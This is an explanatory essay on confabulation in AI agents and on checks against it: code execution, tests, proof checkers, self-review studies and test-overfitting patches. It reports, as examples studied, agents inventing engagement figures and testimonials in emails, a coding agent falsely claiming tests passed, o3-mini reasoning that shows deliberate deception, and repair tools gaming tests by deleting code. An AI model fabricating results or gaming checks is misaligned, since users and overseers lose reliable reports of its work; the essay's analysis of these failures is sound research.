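# Code execution and proof checking as checks on confabulation in AI agents

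## What confabulation is and what an outside check adds

Confabulation is a term from psychiatry for false memories that a patient reports in good faith. Researchers now also use it for language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model confabulates when it presents a fluent, specific claim as established although nothing it has seen or done supports it. The problem is most serious in agents, which are language models that work in steps, calling tools and reading the results. An agent may report a total it never computed or a test it never ran, and its later steps build on that report. One remedy is to check the claim with a program outside the model, such as an interpreter, a test suite or a proof checker, whose result does not depend on how persuasive the text is.

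The US standards agency's guidance on generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". For agents, it makes more sense to define it as a claim made without support. A guessed total then counts as confabulation even if it happens to be right, because a reader cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one. NIST attributes confabulation to the way models predict the next word or piece of a word from the statistics of their training data, a process that can produce a plausible number whether or not anything was calculated. According to *Confabulation* (2024), one reason to drop the more familiar word, "hallucination", is that it suggests a machine with sensory experiences.

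An honest mistake is a claim based on bad support, whereas a confabulation has no support. For example, an agent that runs the tests and misreads the log has made a mistake, but one that reports a result with no log has confabulated. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a related distinction based on what the model knows. It classes errors that come from absent or inaccessible knowledge as confabulation, and separates them from errors that occur even though the model has the relevant knowledge.

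Lying, unlike confabulation, requires an intention to mislead. The psychiatric literature describes human confabulation as "honest lying", a phrase that *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) applies to models. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to carry out an algorithm exactly and give the result. They argue that on such requests, which are beyond the model's abilities, the written reasoning often shows deliberate deception, whereas an observer cannot tell deception from hallucination in a model that shows no reasoning. An outside check can catch the error without settling this question, because recomputing the result exposes a wrong number regardless of what produced it.

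Three examples will be useful later on.

- **An invented value.** AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents built on Anthropic's Claude models that put made-up engagement numbers and testimonials into emails. The reasoning behind the numbers consisted of a note that growth metrics would "demonstrate relevance".
- **An invented action.** A coding agent finishes with "I ran the test suite and all 48 tests pass", and the record of the session contains no test run.
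- **An invented proof step.** Halfway through a proof, a model writes that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, and goes on from there. The claim holds for every n from 0 to 39 and fails at 40.

### The agent loop

An agent receives outside evidence through a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. An ordinary program called the harness combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the context, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply is a request, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing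 message.

If a user asks how many rows in a data file lack a date, a model without tools can only produce a plausible number. A model in an agent loop can write three lines of code, which the harness runs. The interpreter's output, say 1,847, then enters the context as text that the model did not compose, and the model can use that figure in everything it writes afterwards.

In its basic form, the loop does not require the model to request the computation, and the model's closing message is generated text like any other. The model can end the turn with "I added the file you asked for" even if it didn't, unless someone has built the harness to check that the file exists.

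### Asking the model to check itself

The simplest check would be to have the model review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on that year's models in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They prompted each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems and answer again, with no new information at any stage. On a sample of 200 school-level word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. The researchers' explanation was that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". When they instead used the true answers to decide when to stop revising, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. Revision could therefore help if something outside the model kept it from overwriting correct answers.

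Those models are long out of date, but the difficulty has not gone away. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, repeated the exercise with 29 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on a reading-comprehension benchmark, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. That is 39 of 82, so a second look is close to a coin toss if one knows nothing else about the model and the task. Zhang gives a formula that explains much of the variation. If a is the share of answers that are right at the start, then

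change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

where the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers on the reading benchmark and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, which sounds like a good trade. But about 89% of its answers were right to begin with, so it gained 122 and lost 159. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B spoiled 19% of its right answers on GSM8K and still gained 25.5 points, because it had started at 17%. With fixed rates, then, the better the model already is, the less this kind of review is worth.

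A model that can solve a problem can still be poor at noticing when it has failed to. Part of the reason may be that it reviews its answer using the same signal that selected the answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) theorizes that this signal is by definition strongest at the selected answer, so the review will approve it. However, the paper also finds a separate internal signal that predicts which errors a model can correct.

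The position of the error in the conversation may also matter. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. One model objected when a user said that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same sentence was planted in its own reply, it stopped without correcting it. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap. Planted errors make this fix look more effective than it is, though. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models also don't always judge their own work more leniently. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*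 (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own proofs about as accurately as those of OpenAI's o3 (91% against 89%), and that o3 was fooled less often by Gemini's proofs than by its own but showed no compelling bias overall. I don't think these results show that models miss their own errors because they favor their own work.

 The likelier trouble is missing information: the second reading has nothing to go on that the first lacked.

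Having a model review its own answer does help when the checking is close to mechanical. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that satisfy them. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. A second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, the gains were smaller and less even, and the rate of right answers turned wrong reached 13% for one model. Review seems to help when a rule can determine whether an answer is right, and a program applies such a rule more dependably than a language model does.

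Agents show the same contrast. In *Vestrum* (2026), an auditor that reread finished answers on a memory benchmark rewrote 82 of 120, repairing 5 and breaking 9. A check that compared each note with its source passage as the note was written repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined during development. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends allowing another attempt when an outside observation has changed the evidence, not merely because the last attempt failed.

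### How much a pass is worth

A checker is any program outside the model that accepts or rejects the model's output. It can make two kinds of error: a false pass, where it accepts a wrong answer, and a false rejection, where it rejects a right one. Getting the same verdict twice from the same check rules out neither. *VReAct* (2026) states that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness." A fixed rule accepts any answer that is wrong in a way the rule does not cover.

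How far to trust a pass depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of candidate answers that are right before any check, t the probability that the checker passes a right one, and f the probability that it passes a wrong one. Then

share of passing candidates that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If 600 of 1,000 candidates are right (p = 0.6) and the checker passes 95% of those (t = 0.95), 570 right candidates pass. If it also passes 20% of the 400 wrong ones (f = 0.2), 80 wrong candidates pass, and 88% of the 650 passing candidates are right. With a laxer checker (f = 0.6), 240 wrong candidates pass and the share that is right falls to 70%.

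On a hard task, with p = 0.02, only 20 of 1,000 candidates are right. A strict checker, with f = 0.05, passes 19 of them, but it also passes 49 of the 980 wrong ones. So only 28% of the passing candidates are right, even though the checker rejects 95% of wrong answers. To reach 88%, as on the easy task, f would have to fall to about 0.003, roughly one-seventieth of the value used there.

Real checkers can be much less strict than any of these. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, measured one in a spreadsheet agent sold by the company Leni. The checker recalculated every formula in a separate engine, and a small model then compared the values with the task. It flagged only about 20% of the failing tasks, which makes f roughly 0.8. If 90% of the workbooks were right before the check and all of those passed, just under 92% of the workbooks that passed would be right.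 This is a vendor's test of its own product, but the result is not flattering, since the check rescued only 6 of 400 tasks. When the model that had written the workbooks did the comparison instead, the check rescued 2. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to rely on.

If attempts are independent and p, t and f stay the same, an agent with a low p can retry until an answer passes, but this doesn't make the passing answer more likely to be right. Each attempt passes with probability q = pt + (1 − p)f, and is both right and passing with probability pt. The first answer to pass is therefore right with probability pt/q, however many attempts it takes. On the hard task q is 0.068, so a single attempt usually fails the check. After fifty attempts something has passed in 97% of cases, but only 28% of those passes are right. The agent now delivers a right answer about 27% of the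 time instead of 2%, and a wrong answer that passed the check about 70% of the time instead of 5%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model, checked them with a coding benchmark's ordinary tests, and then judged those that passed using a much larger set of tests. A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries. When the researchers penalized each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. This is consistent with the arithmetic above. If only 28% of passing answers are right, delivering one does more harm than good unless the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.4 times the benefit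 of a right one.

Agents seldom retry blindly. An error message can guide the next attempt and raise p, which is much of the benefit of running code. It can also lead the agent towards whatever the checker happens to accept, which raises f.

### Tests and proofs

Most checks on agents are tests. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it checks only a sample of the program's behaviour. For example, the false claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n passes a test on every number from 0 to 39, but fails at n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. How often tests miss errors depends on which inputs the tester picked.

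A sound proof covers every case of its statement, so Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles, with f equal to zero. The formula then gives 100% for any p above zero. A proof checker may well reject a correct argument because it is incomplete or badly written, but a low t only means more attempts are needed.

Proof assistants make this possible. They let people or models write statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a machine to check. The best-known are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Users rarely spell out every logical step. Instead, they write short commands, called tactics, that search for steps or fill them in. In Lean and Rocq, the tactics build a complete formal object called the proof term, which a small central program, the kernel, then checks. According to the Rocq manual, the kernel is a type checker. A theorem corresponds to a type, and a proof of it is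 a term of that type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order, and the kernel checks that the function has the type that corresponds to this theorem.

This division of labour, called the de Bruijn criterion, makes proof assistants suitable for checking a language model. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. The kernel checks a model's proof term exactly as it would a mathematician's, however the model arrived at it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that users can extract the finished terms and verify them without trusting the larger system that built them.

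An outside check still has a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the check to mean what it seems to mean. For a test, this includes the interpreter, the expected answers and the harness that reports the result. For a proof, it includes the axioms and the kernel, where a bug could let a false theorem through. It also includes the statement being proved, because Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the intended one. For example, an agent could prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n below 40, and the kernel would accept the proof even if the user had asked about every n.

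## Running code instead of guessing its result

The simplest outside check is to let an interpreter compute a value that the model would otherwise guess. Suppose a user asks how many days there are from 3 March 2019 to 17 August 2026. A model without tools may get it right, especially if it works through the years first. It may also write 2,722, which leaves out the leap days of 2020 and 2024.

With an interpreter available, the model can write a program instead:

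```
from datetime import date
print((date(2026, 8, 17) - date(2019, 3, 3)).days)
```

The harness runs these two lines in Python, usually in a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what the program can reach). Python converts each date to a day count, subtracts one from the other, prints 2724 and exits with code 0, which signals no error. Once the output is in the context, the model only has to copy a number from a few lines above, which is far easier than calendar arithmetic.

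Running the code makes only the calculation reliable. The model still has to turn the question into a program and the printed value into a sentence, and it can make a mistake in either step. If the user wanted to know how many days an insurance policy was in force, counting both the first day and the last, the right answer would be 2,725, but the program would still print 2,724 every time it ran. The interpreter cannot catch this mistake because it receives only the program.

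Even then, the run leaves two lines of code that anyone can read and rerun. A reader who knows that subtracting dates leaves out one of the endpoints can spot the problem and add 1. If the agent had given only a number, the reader couldn't see how it was calculated.

### How agents came to run code

Early prompting methods had models both reason and calculate in words. According to *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of the field by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), models are often good at proposing steps but unreliable at carrying out the arithmetic or logic. In two methods from 2022–23, program-aided language models and program-of-thoughts prompting, the model writes its reasoning as a program and an interpreter computes the answer.

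ReAct, from the same period, supplied the agent loop, in which the model writes out its reasoning between tool calls. A later method, CodeAct, made code the format for the model's actions (*Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, 2026). The model can then write one short program that calls several tools and loops over their results, instead of requesting one tool at a time. Self-debugging added a repair step, in which the harness returns a failed program to the model with the test messages and asks for a corrected version.

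Coding agents now do all of this by default. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted the test runs in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Every combination of agent and model ran tests, on average 8.8 times per task. The rate ranged from 2.0 runs per task for GPT-5.2 in a minimal harness to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands, a fuller one. Late runs passed more often than early ones, as one would expect if agents first reproduce a bug and then confirm the fix.

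### Execution or just more attempts?

Retrying without feedback also solves more tasks, so researchers have to compare the feedback loop with the same number of independent attempts to find out whether the feedback itself helps.

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *RLEF* (reinforcement learning with execution feedback) and also trained models to use the feedback better. They cite earlier work in which independent samples matched or beat repair loops on an equal budget. Their tasks came from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, each with a few public tests, often only one, and a larger private set. The model writes a Python solution and the harness runs the public tests. If any fail, the model receives the failing input with the expected and actual output, or a note that the program crashed or ran too long. It can submit up to three solutions.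 In training, the final solution receives a reward of +1 if it passes every public and private test and −1 otherwise.

One of their transcripts shows how the messages can steer a model. The task is to find the largest remainder from dividing one number by another when both lie in a given range. For the range 8 to 26, the first program printed 13, and the feedback gave the expected answer, 12. The second program tried every divisor, which gives the right answer but takes far too long on ranges up to a billion. The feedback reported the timeout. The third program calculated the best divisor directly and passed all the tests, including the private ones.

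The table gives the percentage of CodeContests test problems that each model solved with a budget of three answers.

| Model | Three independent answers | Up to three turns with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |

Without the training, the Llama models did about as well with feedback as with independent answers. They often submitted the same program again, even though the message pointed out the error. After training, the 70B model scored almost 10 points higher with feedback than with independent answers. The 8B model's gap of 6.3 points slightly overstates its improvement, because its score on independent answers had dropped by 2 points.

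The researchers ran two controls to test whether the trained models used the messages. In one, they replaced the real feedback with output from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem, but still stopped the conversation once a program passed the public tests. The models then repaired far fewer errors. The chance that a single conversation ended in a correct program fell, and the loss grew as the researchers allowed more turns. However, the chance that at least one of ten conversations succeeded barely changed. The researchers' explanation is that a model with useless feedback tries one different program after another, and some of those work. Part of what looks like debugging therefore comes from making more attempts.

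In the second control, the researchers trained the 8B model without the public test results. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, against 16.0% with normal training and 10.5% with no training. This version also lost the signal to stop once the public tests passed, so the 5-point gap from normal training measures the combined effect of the test results and the stop signal.

These models are two years old, so GPT-4o's score of 24.3% is a poor guide to what an agent can do in late 2026. The more durable finding is that a model can lack the skill of using an error message, so giving it an interpreter does not guarantee that it will act on the output.

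### What the message contains

How well a model can use a failed attempt also depends on what the checker reports. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) varied only the checker's report, using a harness called VeriHarness. Their tasks were 50 small text adventures in which the model had to submit a plan of at most four commands, such as "go east" or "take spork". The harness ran each plan from the start of the game and gave the model up to four attempts to win.

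With the raw error message, which indicated only that a given command was not admissible, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 of the 50 games and Llama 3.1 8B won 8. When the feedback also included the position of the bad command, the command itself and up to 12 commands that would have been valid there, they won 36 and 29. Nearly all of the gain came from the list of valid commands. Without it, the models won 18 and 9. Presenting the same information as a structured record or as ordinary prose made almost no difference.

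Extra attempts did not help when the models received only the raw error. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won 4 and Llama won 2, whether they had four, six or eight attempts. With the full feedback and eight attempts, Qwen won 12 and Llama won 11.

An effect this large probably won't carry over to ordinary programming. A list of at most 12 valid commands makes the problem close to multiple choice, and few bugs come with such a list. A typical Python error report gives the line and what went wrong there, which is closer to the feedback that barely helped. A failed test that shows the expected value gives more information. A harness can also list the valid options when there are few of them. For example, if the model calls a function that isn't in a module, the harness can list the module's functions.

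Ray and Goyal also tried 15 short programming tasks with one visible test each. Qwen's first answer passed the visible test every time, but the hidden tests showed that one of the 15 programs was wrong. Better feedback could not have helped with that program, because it had passed the visible test and the harness had no failure to report.

### Names that do not exist

Running code catches one type of confabulation without anyone having to write a test or know the right answer in advance. If a model calls a function that a library does not have, imports a package that is not installed or opens a file that does not exist, the program stops with an error that names the missing item.

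In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. From a public collection of 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, they kept at most one failed and one successful run for each bug report. That left 4,398 runs with 120,801 tool calls. Human annotators confirmed that 9,595 of these calls, about 8%, relied on something that was not there. At least one such call appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones.

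About 43% of the bad calls involved wrong files or folders. Another 24% involved missing modules or packages, and 17% involved functions or other names that the code did not define. Most of the rest broke the rules of the agent's own tools. Many of the bad calls were close to correct. One agent tried to import `env` from a module that had only `Env`, and another looked for `textual.src` when the folder was `src/textual`. Even these small errors fit the definition of confabulation used here, because the agent treated a plausible name as a known one without looking.

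Recovering from such a call takes extra work, though detecting it doesn't. Shan and colleagues could trace 1,606 episodes from the first bad call onwards. In about 70% of them, the agent eventually ran the intended command with the right name or path, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, and that users pay for). In the other 30%, the agent never retried the command and continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task. The missing name may not have caused the failure, since an agent struggling with an unfamiliar codebase will probably guess more names and also fail more often.

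A program can check most of these names before the call runs. StateMirror, a tool built by Shan and colleagues, identifies the files, modules and names that each proposed call depends on and looks for them in the live repository. On 2,508 labelled calls, it found 72% of the bad ones, and 94% of its warnings were correct. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per call. Three language models that judged the same calls found between 45% and 54% of the bad ones, with median times of 15 to 18 seconds. In live use on 79 tasks, StateMirror cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved. The savings are modest because the interpreter would have caught most of these errors a moment later.

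Running code doesn't catch every invented name. Python looks up a function only when it reaches the line that calls it, so a made-up function in a branch the run never enters causes no error. A guessed name can also exist but refer to something else, and the program then carries on with the wrong thing.

### Code that runs and computes the wrong quantity

A run without errors shows that a program is executable, but not that its result is scientifically valid. *Execution-Grounded Agents* concerns code that compiles, runs and looks plausible but violates the physics needed for a valid result. One of its test cases is a 2014 machine-learning challenge built on simulated data from the search for the Higgs boson. To get a valid result there, a program has to weight the simulated events correctly, recognize the placeholders for missing values, and use the challenge's own formula for the significance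 of a discovery, but Python doesn't enforce any of these rules.

The placeholders show how such an error can go undetected. Suppose a column holds particle masses of around 50, with −999 wherever a measurement is missing. If the program averages the whole column, it runs without an error message but gives the wrong result. With 10% of the entries missing, it reports 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 999 = −54.9, which a rule that masses cannot be negative would catch. With only 2% missing, the average is about 29, which is far too low but still plausible, and the rule would not catch it.

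*Execution-Grounded Agents* addresses this with a checker that contains the scientific knowledge. The checker reports crashes, numerical results outside a set tolerance, and violations of rules such as the one about mass. A search procedure generates several candidate programs and uses these reports to decide which to develop further. This raised Llama 3.1 70B's pass rate on 50 scientific coding tasks from 58% to 84%. The gain combines the effects of the checker's knowledge and the extra attempts made during the search.

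Someone also had to write the physics into the checker beforehand. That can be worth the effort for an analysis that a laboratory runs every week. A one-off question, such as the number of days in an insurance period, usually has no such checker, so someone has to read the program to catch its mistakes.

### When imagined execution is good enough

A model can also predict what a program would print by working through the code line by line. The evidence is mixed on whether this is much worse than running the code.

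*SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) compares running code with having a model trace it. The system has GPT-4o write a solution to a programming problem, then runs the solution against checks on properties that the result should have (a sorted list, for example, should be as long as the original). It solved 77.0% of 165 CodeContests problems this way, but only 69.1%, or about 13 fewer problems, when the model traced the code instead of running it. The paper illustrates this kind of error with a program that should rotate the list [1, 2, 3] one place to the right, giving [3, 1, 2], but returns [2, 3, 1]. The model traced the code and wrongly passed it, while a real run exposed the mismatch.

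However, removing other parts of the system lowered the score more. SolidCoder solved only 53.3% of the problems without a planning step in which the model lists awkward inputs before it writes any code. On these problems, then, misjudging what the program had to do caused more failures than misjudging what it did. Without an early step in which the model traces its new code on a sample input, SolidCoder solved 64.0%, so this imagined run, used as a first filter, contributed at least as much as the real one. But removing the imagined run and removing the real one gave results only about eight problems apart, and Lee and Huang ran this comparison with one model on one benchmark, so the order could easily change.

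Training can make a model much better at predicting what code will do. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained CWM, an open-weight coding model from Meta, to predict the output of programs, including its own. The model then wrote a solution, predicted its output on the public tests and revised the solution if the predicted output looked wrong. It solved 63.2% of one set of competition problems this way, compared with 65.3% when it saw the real output. On a second set, the figures were 62.3% and 63.8%. A version trained only to solve problems, which answered once, scored 60.8% and 61.0% on the two sets. Simulated feedback gave about half the gain of real feedback, though both gains include the benefit of extra attempts.

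Models without this training did worse with the same procedure than with a single answer. Qwen3-32B lost 10.6 points on the first set and 20.1 on the second. According to Maimon and colleagues, the untrained models struggled to predict the output and ignored the feedback. This fits the earlier evidence that having a model review its own answer often makes the answer worse.

The gap is wider for whole codebases. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate the output of commands in a software project, so that an agent could work without a real environment to run the code in. An agent that solved 68.4% of SWE-bench tasks with real output solved 60.2% with simulated output. Even the lower figure overstates how well the simulator would work in real use, because it was given the correct fix for each bug, which would not exist there. Simulated sessions worked as well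 as real ones for training, however. A model trained on 5,700 simulated sessions solved 52.2% of the tasks, against 51.4% for one trained on the same number of real sessions. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents can tolerate small errors in a command's output because they keep exploring and correct themselves later.

The most surprising result is that coding agents solved almost as many tasks when they could not run code. Lin and colleagues gave Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2) 200 SWE-bench tasks each, once with free use of tests and scripts, and once with instructions not to run them and without the software that the projects need. Without running code, Claude Code solved 63% of the tasks in one half of the sample and 64% in the other, compared with 64% and 67% when it could run code. Codex solved 74% and 73% without running code, compared with 73% and 75%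 when it could. Execution raised the solve rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points across the four comparisons. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens when it could not run code.

One reason for caution is that Claude Code did not fully obey the instruction. When the researchers blocked test runs outright on half of the sample, it solved 63% instead of 67%. With 100 tasks in each comparison, that difference could be real or due to chance. The bugs are also public, so the models may have seen the fixes in training, although Codex almost never wrote the same fix twice and Claude Code did so only 24% of the time. Many of the bugs were simple enough that the agents finished in a single edit. When Claude Code and Codex failed, their work had usually passed the tests they chose to run, so those tests could not have revealed the mistakes.

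All of these experiments count solved problems, so an imagined run only has to be right often enough to point the agent in a useful direction. A value that the agent reports needs to be more reliable than that. When CWM predicted the output of its own programs, it was wrong about one time in five on the first set of problems and one time in seven on the second, and a wrong prediction looks just like a right one. Maimon and colleagues found that simulation was weakest on heavy computation, such as multiplying large numbers or taking logarithms. An interpreter does these calculations in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to let a model guess the results.

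Running a large project's full test suite can take hours and requires a working copy of everything the project depends on. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can often fix a bug without running the full suite. But an agent that hasn't run it has no basis for writing "all tests pass", even if the fix is correct.

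## How much a passing test shows

An agent that has run the tests can truthfully report that they passed, but the user usually wants to know whether the code works. Tests cover only a sample of the code's behaviour, and their checks on the results can be weak. Suppose a function should return the average of a list of numbers. A test that gives it [2, 4, 6] and checks for 4 shows nothing about the empty list, on which the function may divide by zero. A test that only checks that the program doesn't crash shows even less, since a function that always returned 7 would pass it.

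### Program repair before language models

Much of the early evidence comes from automated program repair. A repair tool such as GenProg starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. It generates many small edits, runs the tests on each edited program and keeps one that passes them all.

GenProg reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct patches for only 2 defects. For 37 of the 55, no patch produced the right output even on the tests' own inputs. Some test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, so a program could print a wrong answer and still pass.

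Of 110 GenProg patches that gave the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting code or leaving a function early. If a feature crashes on one tested input and no test checks what the feature is supposed to do, deleting it makes every test pass. Some patches also removed critical checks or introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found test-passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, using corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed the bad patches, and it produced no patches.

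The same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem with two independent test suites in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They ran GenProg on 778 faulty student versions of six small programs from an introductory course. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment, and the researchers generated the other to exercise every branch of a model solution. GenProg's patches passed all the instructor's tests used to guide the repair, but the median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests. The researchers call this overfitting, a machine-learning term for doing well on the training examples and worse on new ones. The patches overfitted more when GenProg had fewer of the instructor's tests. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs.

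A language model also reads the bug report, so it should be less likely to delete a feature blindly, but it can still produce this kind of patch. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) examined 31 patches that GPT-4o wrote for crashes in an operating system kernel (not a proof assistant's kernel). All 31 prevented the crash, but 14 did only that and bore little resemblance to the developers' fixes.

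### When one agent writes both the code and the test

A new bug often comes without a test, so the agent writes its own. The patch and the test can then share an error. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, give the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list:

1. The agent reads the bug report and overlooks this condition.
2. It changes how the function handles lists with something in them.
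3. It writes a test that uses a list with something in it, because that is what it takes the report to be about.
4. The test passes, and the agent concludes that it has fixed the bug, although the function still fails on an empty list.

This is an honest error, unlike the deliberate gaming that the next section covers. Asking the agent for more tests may not help, because it can base them all on the same misreading.

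If the same misreading shapes both the answer and the test, it raises f, the probability that a wrong answer passes. Suppose an independent test would catch 80% of wrong patches, but half of the wrong patches come from a misreading that also shaped the test. The test then passes all of those patches and 20% of the other wrong ones, so f rises from 0.2 to 0.6. In the earlier example, that change cut the share of passing answers that are right from 88% to 70%.

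Revising code until it passes such tests can increase the number of incorrect patches that pass. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 449 tasks in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote patches and a separate tool generated tests. Of the first patches that passed the generated tests, 22% of Claude's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. The models then revised their patches using the generated tests. For each model, the number of patches that passed those tests rose by 22, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o.

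### Giving the test to a separate agent

ExecCritic, built by Tao and colleagues, divides the work between two agents. The Test agent receives the bug report and the faulty code, and writes a test without seeing any attempted repair. The harness accepts the test only if it fails on the faulty code, and the Test agent has five tries. The harness then freezes the accepted test so that nobody can weaken it later.

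The Repair agent writes a patch from the same bug report. The harness runs the frozen test on the patched code and returns the output, but not the test itself. If the test fails, the Repair agent can revise the patch up to five times, or submit it anyway if it judges the test to be wrong. Once the test passes, the harness submits the patch, which counts as solving the task if it passes the benchmark's hidden tests.

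Requiring a test to fail on the faulty code excludes some bad tests, but not all. In the example above, a test on a non-empty list would have passed before the repair, so the harness would have rejected it. If the bug affected all lists, though, a test that omits the empty one would still fail before the repair and be accepted. A test with a wrong expected value would also be accepted, because it fails on faulty and correct code alike.

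One of the real cases also involves an empty list. A bug report for Django, a Python web framework, required the code to raise an error if a setting called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The Repair agent's first patch made the type check conditional on this line:

```
if real_apps:
```

Python treats an empty list as false, so the patched code skipped the check for an empty list. The Test agent had written a test that passed in an empty list and expected an error. The test failed, and the Repair agent changed the line:

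```
if real_apps is not None:
```

The check now ran for an empty list as well, and the test passed.

To measure test quality, Tao and colleagues also ran each test on code with the reference fix, the one the project's developers had adopted. A test succeeds on this measure if it fails before the reference fix and passes after it. The agents never saw the result. Both agents used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, and the researchers also tried tests from OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives percentages of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for quality.

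| Source of the test | Test fails before the reference fix and passes after | Solved by untrained Repair agent | Solved by trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained Test agent | 22.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained Test agent | 62.2 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| One of the benchmark's hidden tests | – | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Tests from the untrained Test agent lowered the untrained Repair agent's score by 3.9 points, or about 20 tasks out of 500, probably because the Repair agent revised good patches to satisfy bad tests. After training, the Test agent wrote tests good enough to help. It was first trained to imitate 5,000 sessions from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for tests that failed before the reference fix, passed after it, and distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones.

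The trained pair scored 11.4 points higher than the untrained Repair agent did without tests. Training the Repair agent accounted for 7.1 of those points, measured without tests, and feedback from the tests added the other 4.3. Tao and colleagues did not match the computing budgets, so part of the 4.3 may come from the extra work of writing tests and revising patches. Extra revision alone is unlikely to explain those 4.3 points, since the same procedure with poor tests lowered the score. But a comparison with independent attempts on the same computing budget, like the one in *RLEF*, would be more convincing.

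When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the tests and the patches, in separate sessions, its score rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, it rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although feedback from one of the hidden tests raised it to 73.4%. The researchers tentatively attribute the smaller gain on Pro to test coverage. The median Pro task has three hidden tests that the fix must turn from failing to passing, compared with one in Verified, so a generated test that targets one behaviour can miss the others. The two agents can also misread the issue report in the same way, so their errors aren't independent even when they work in separate sessions.

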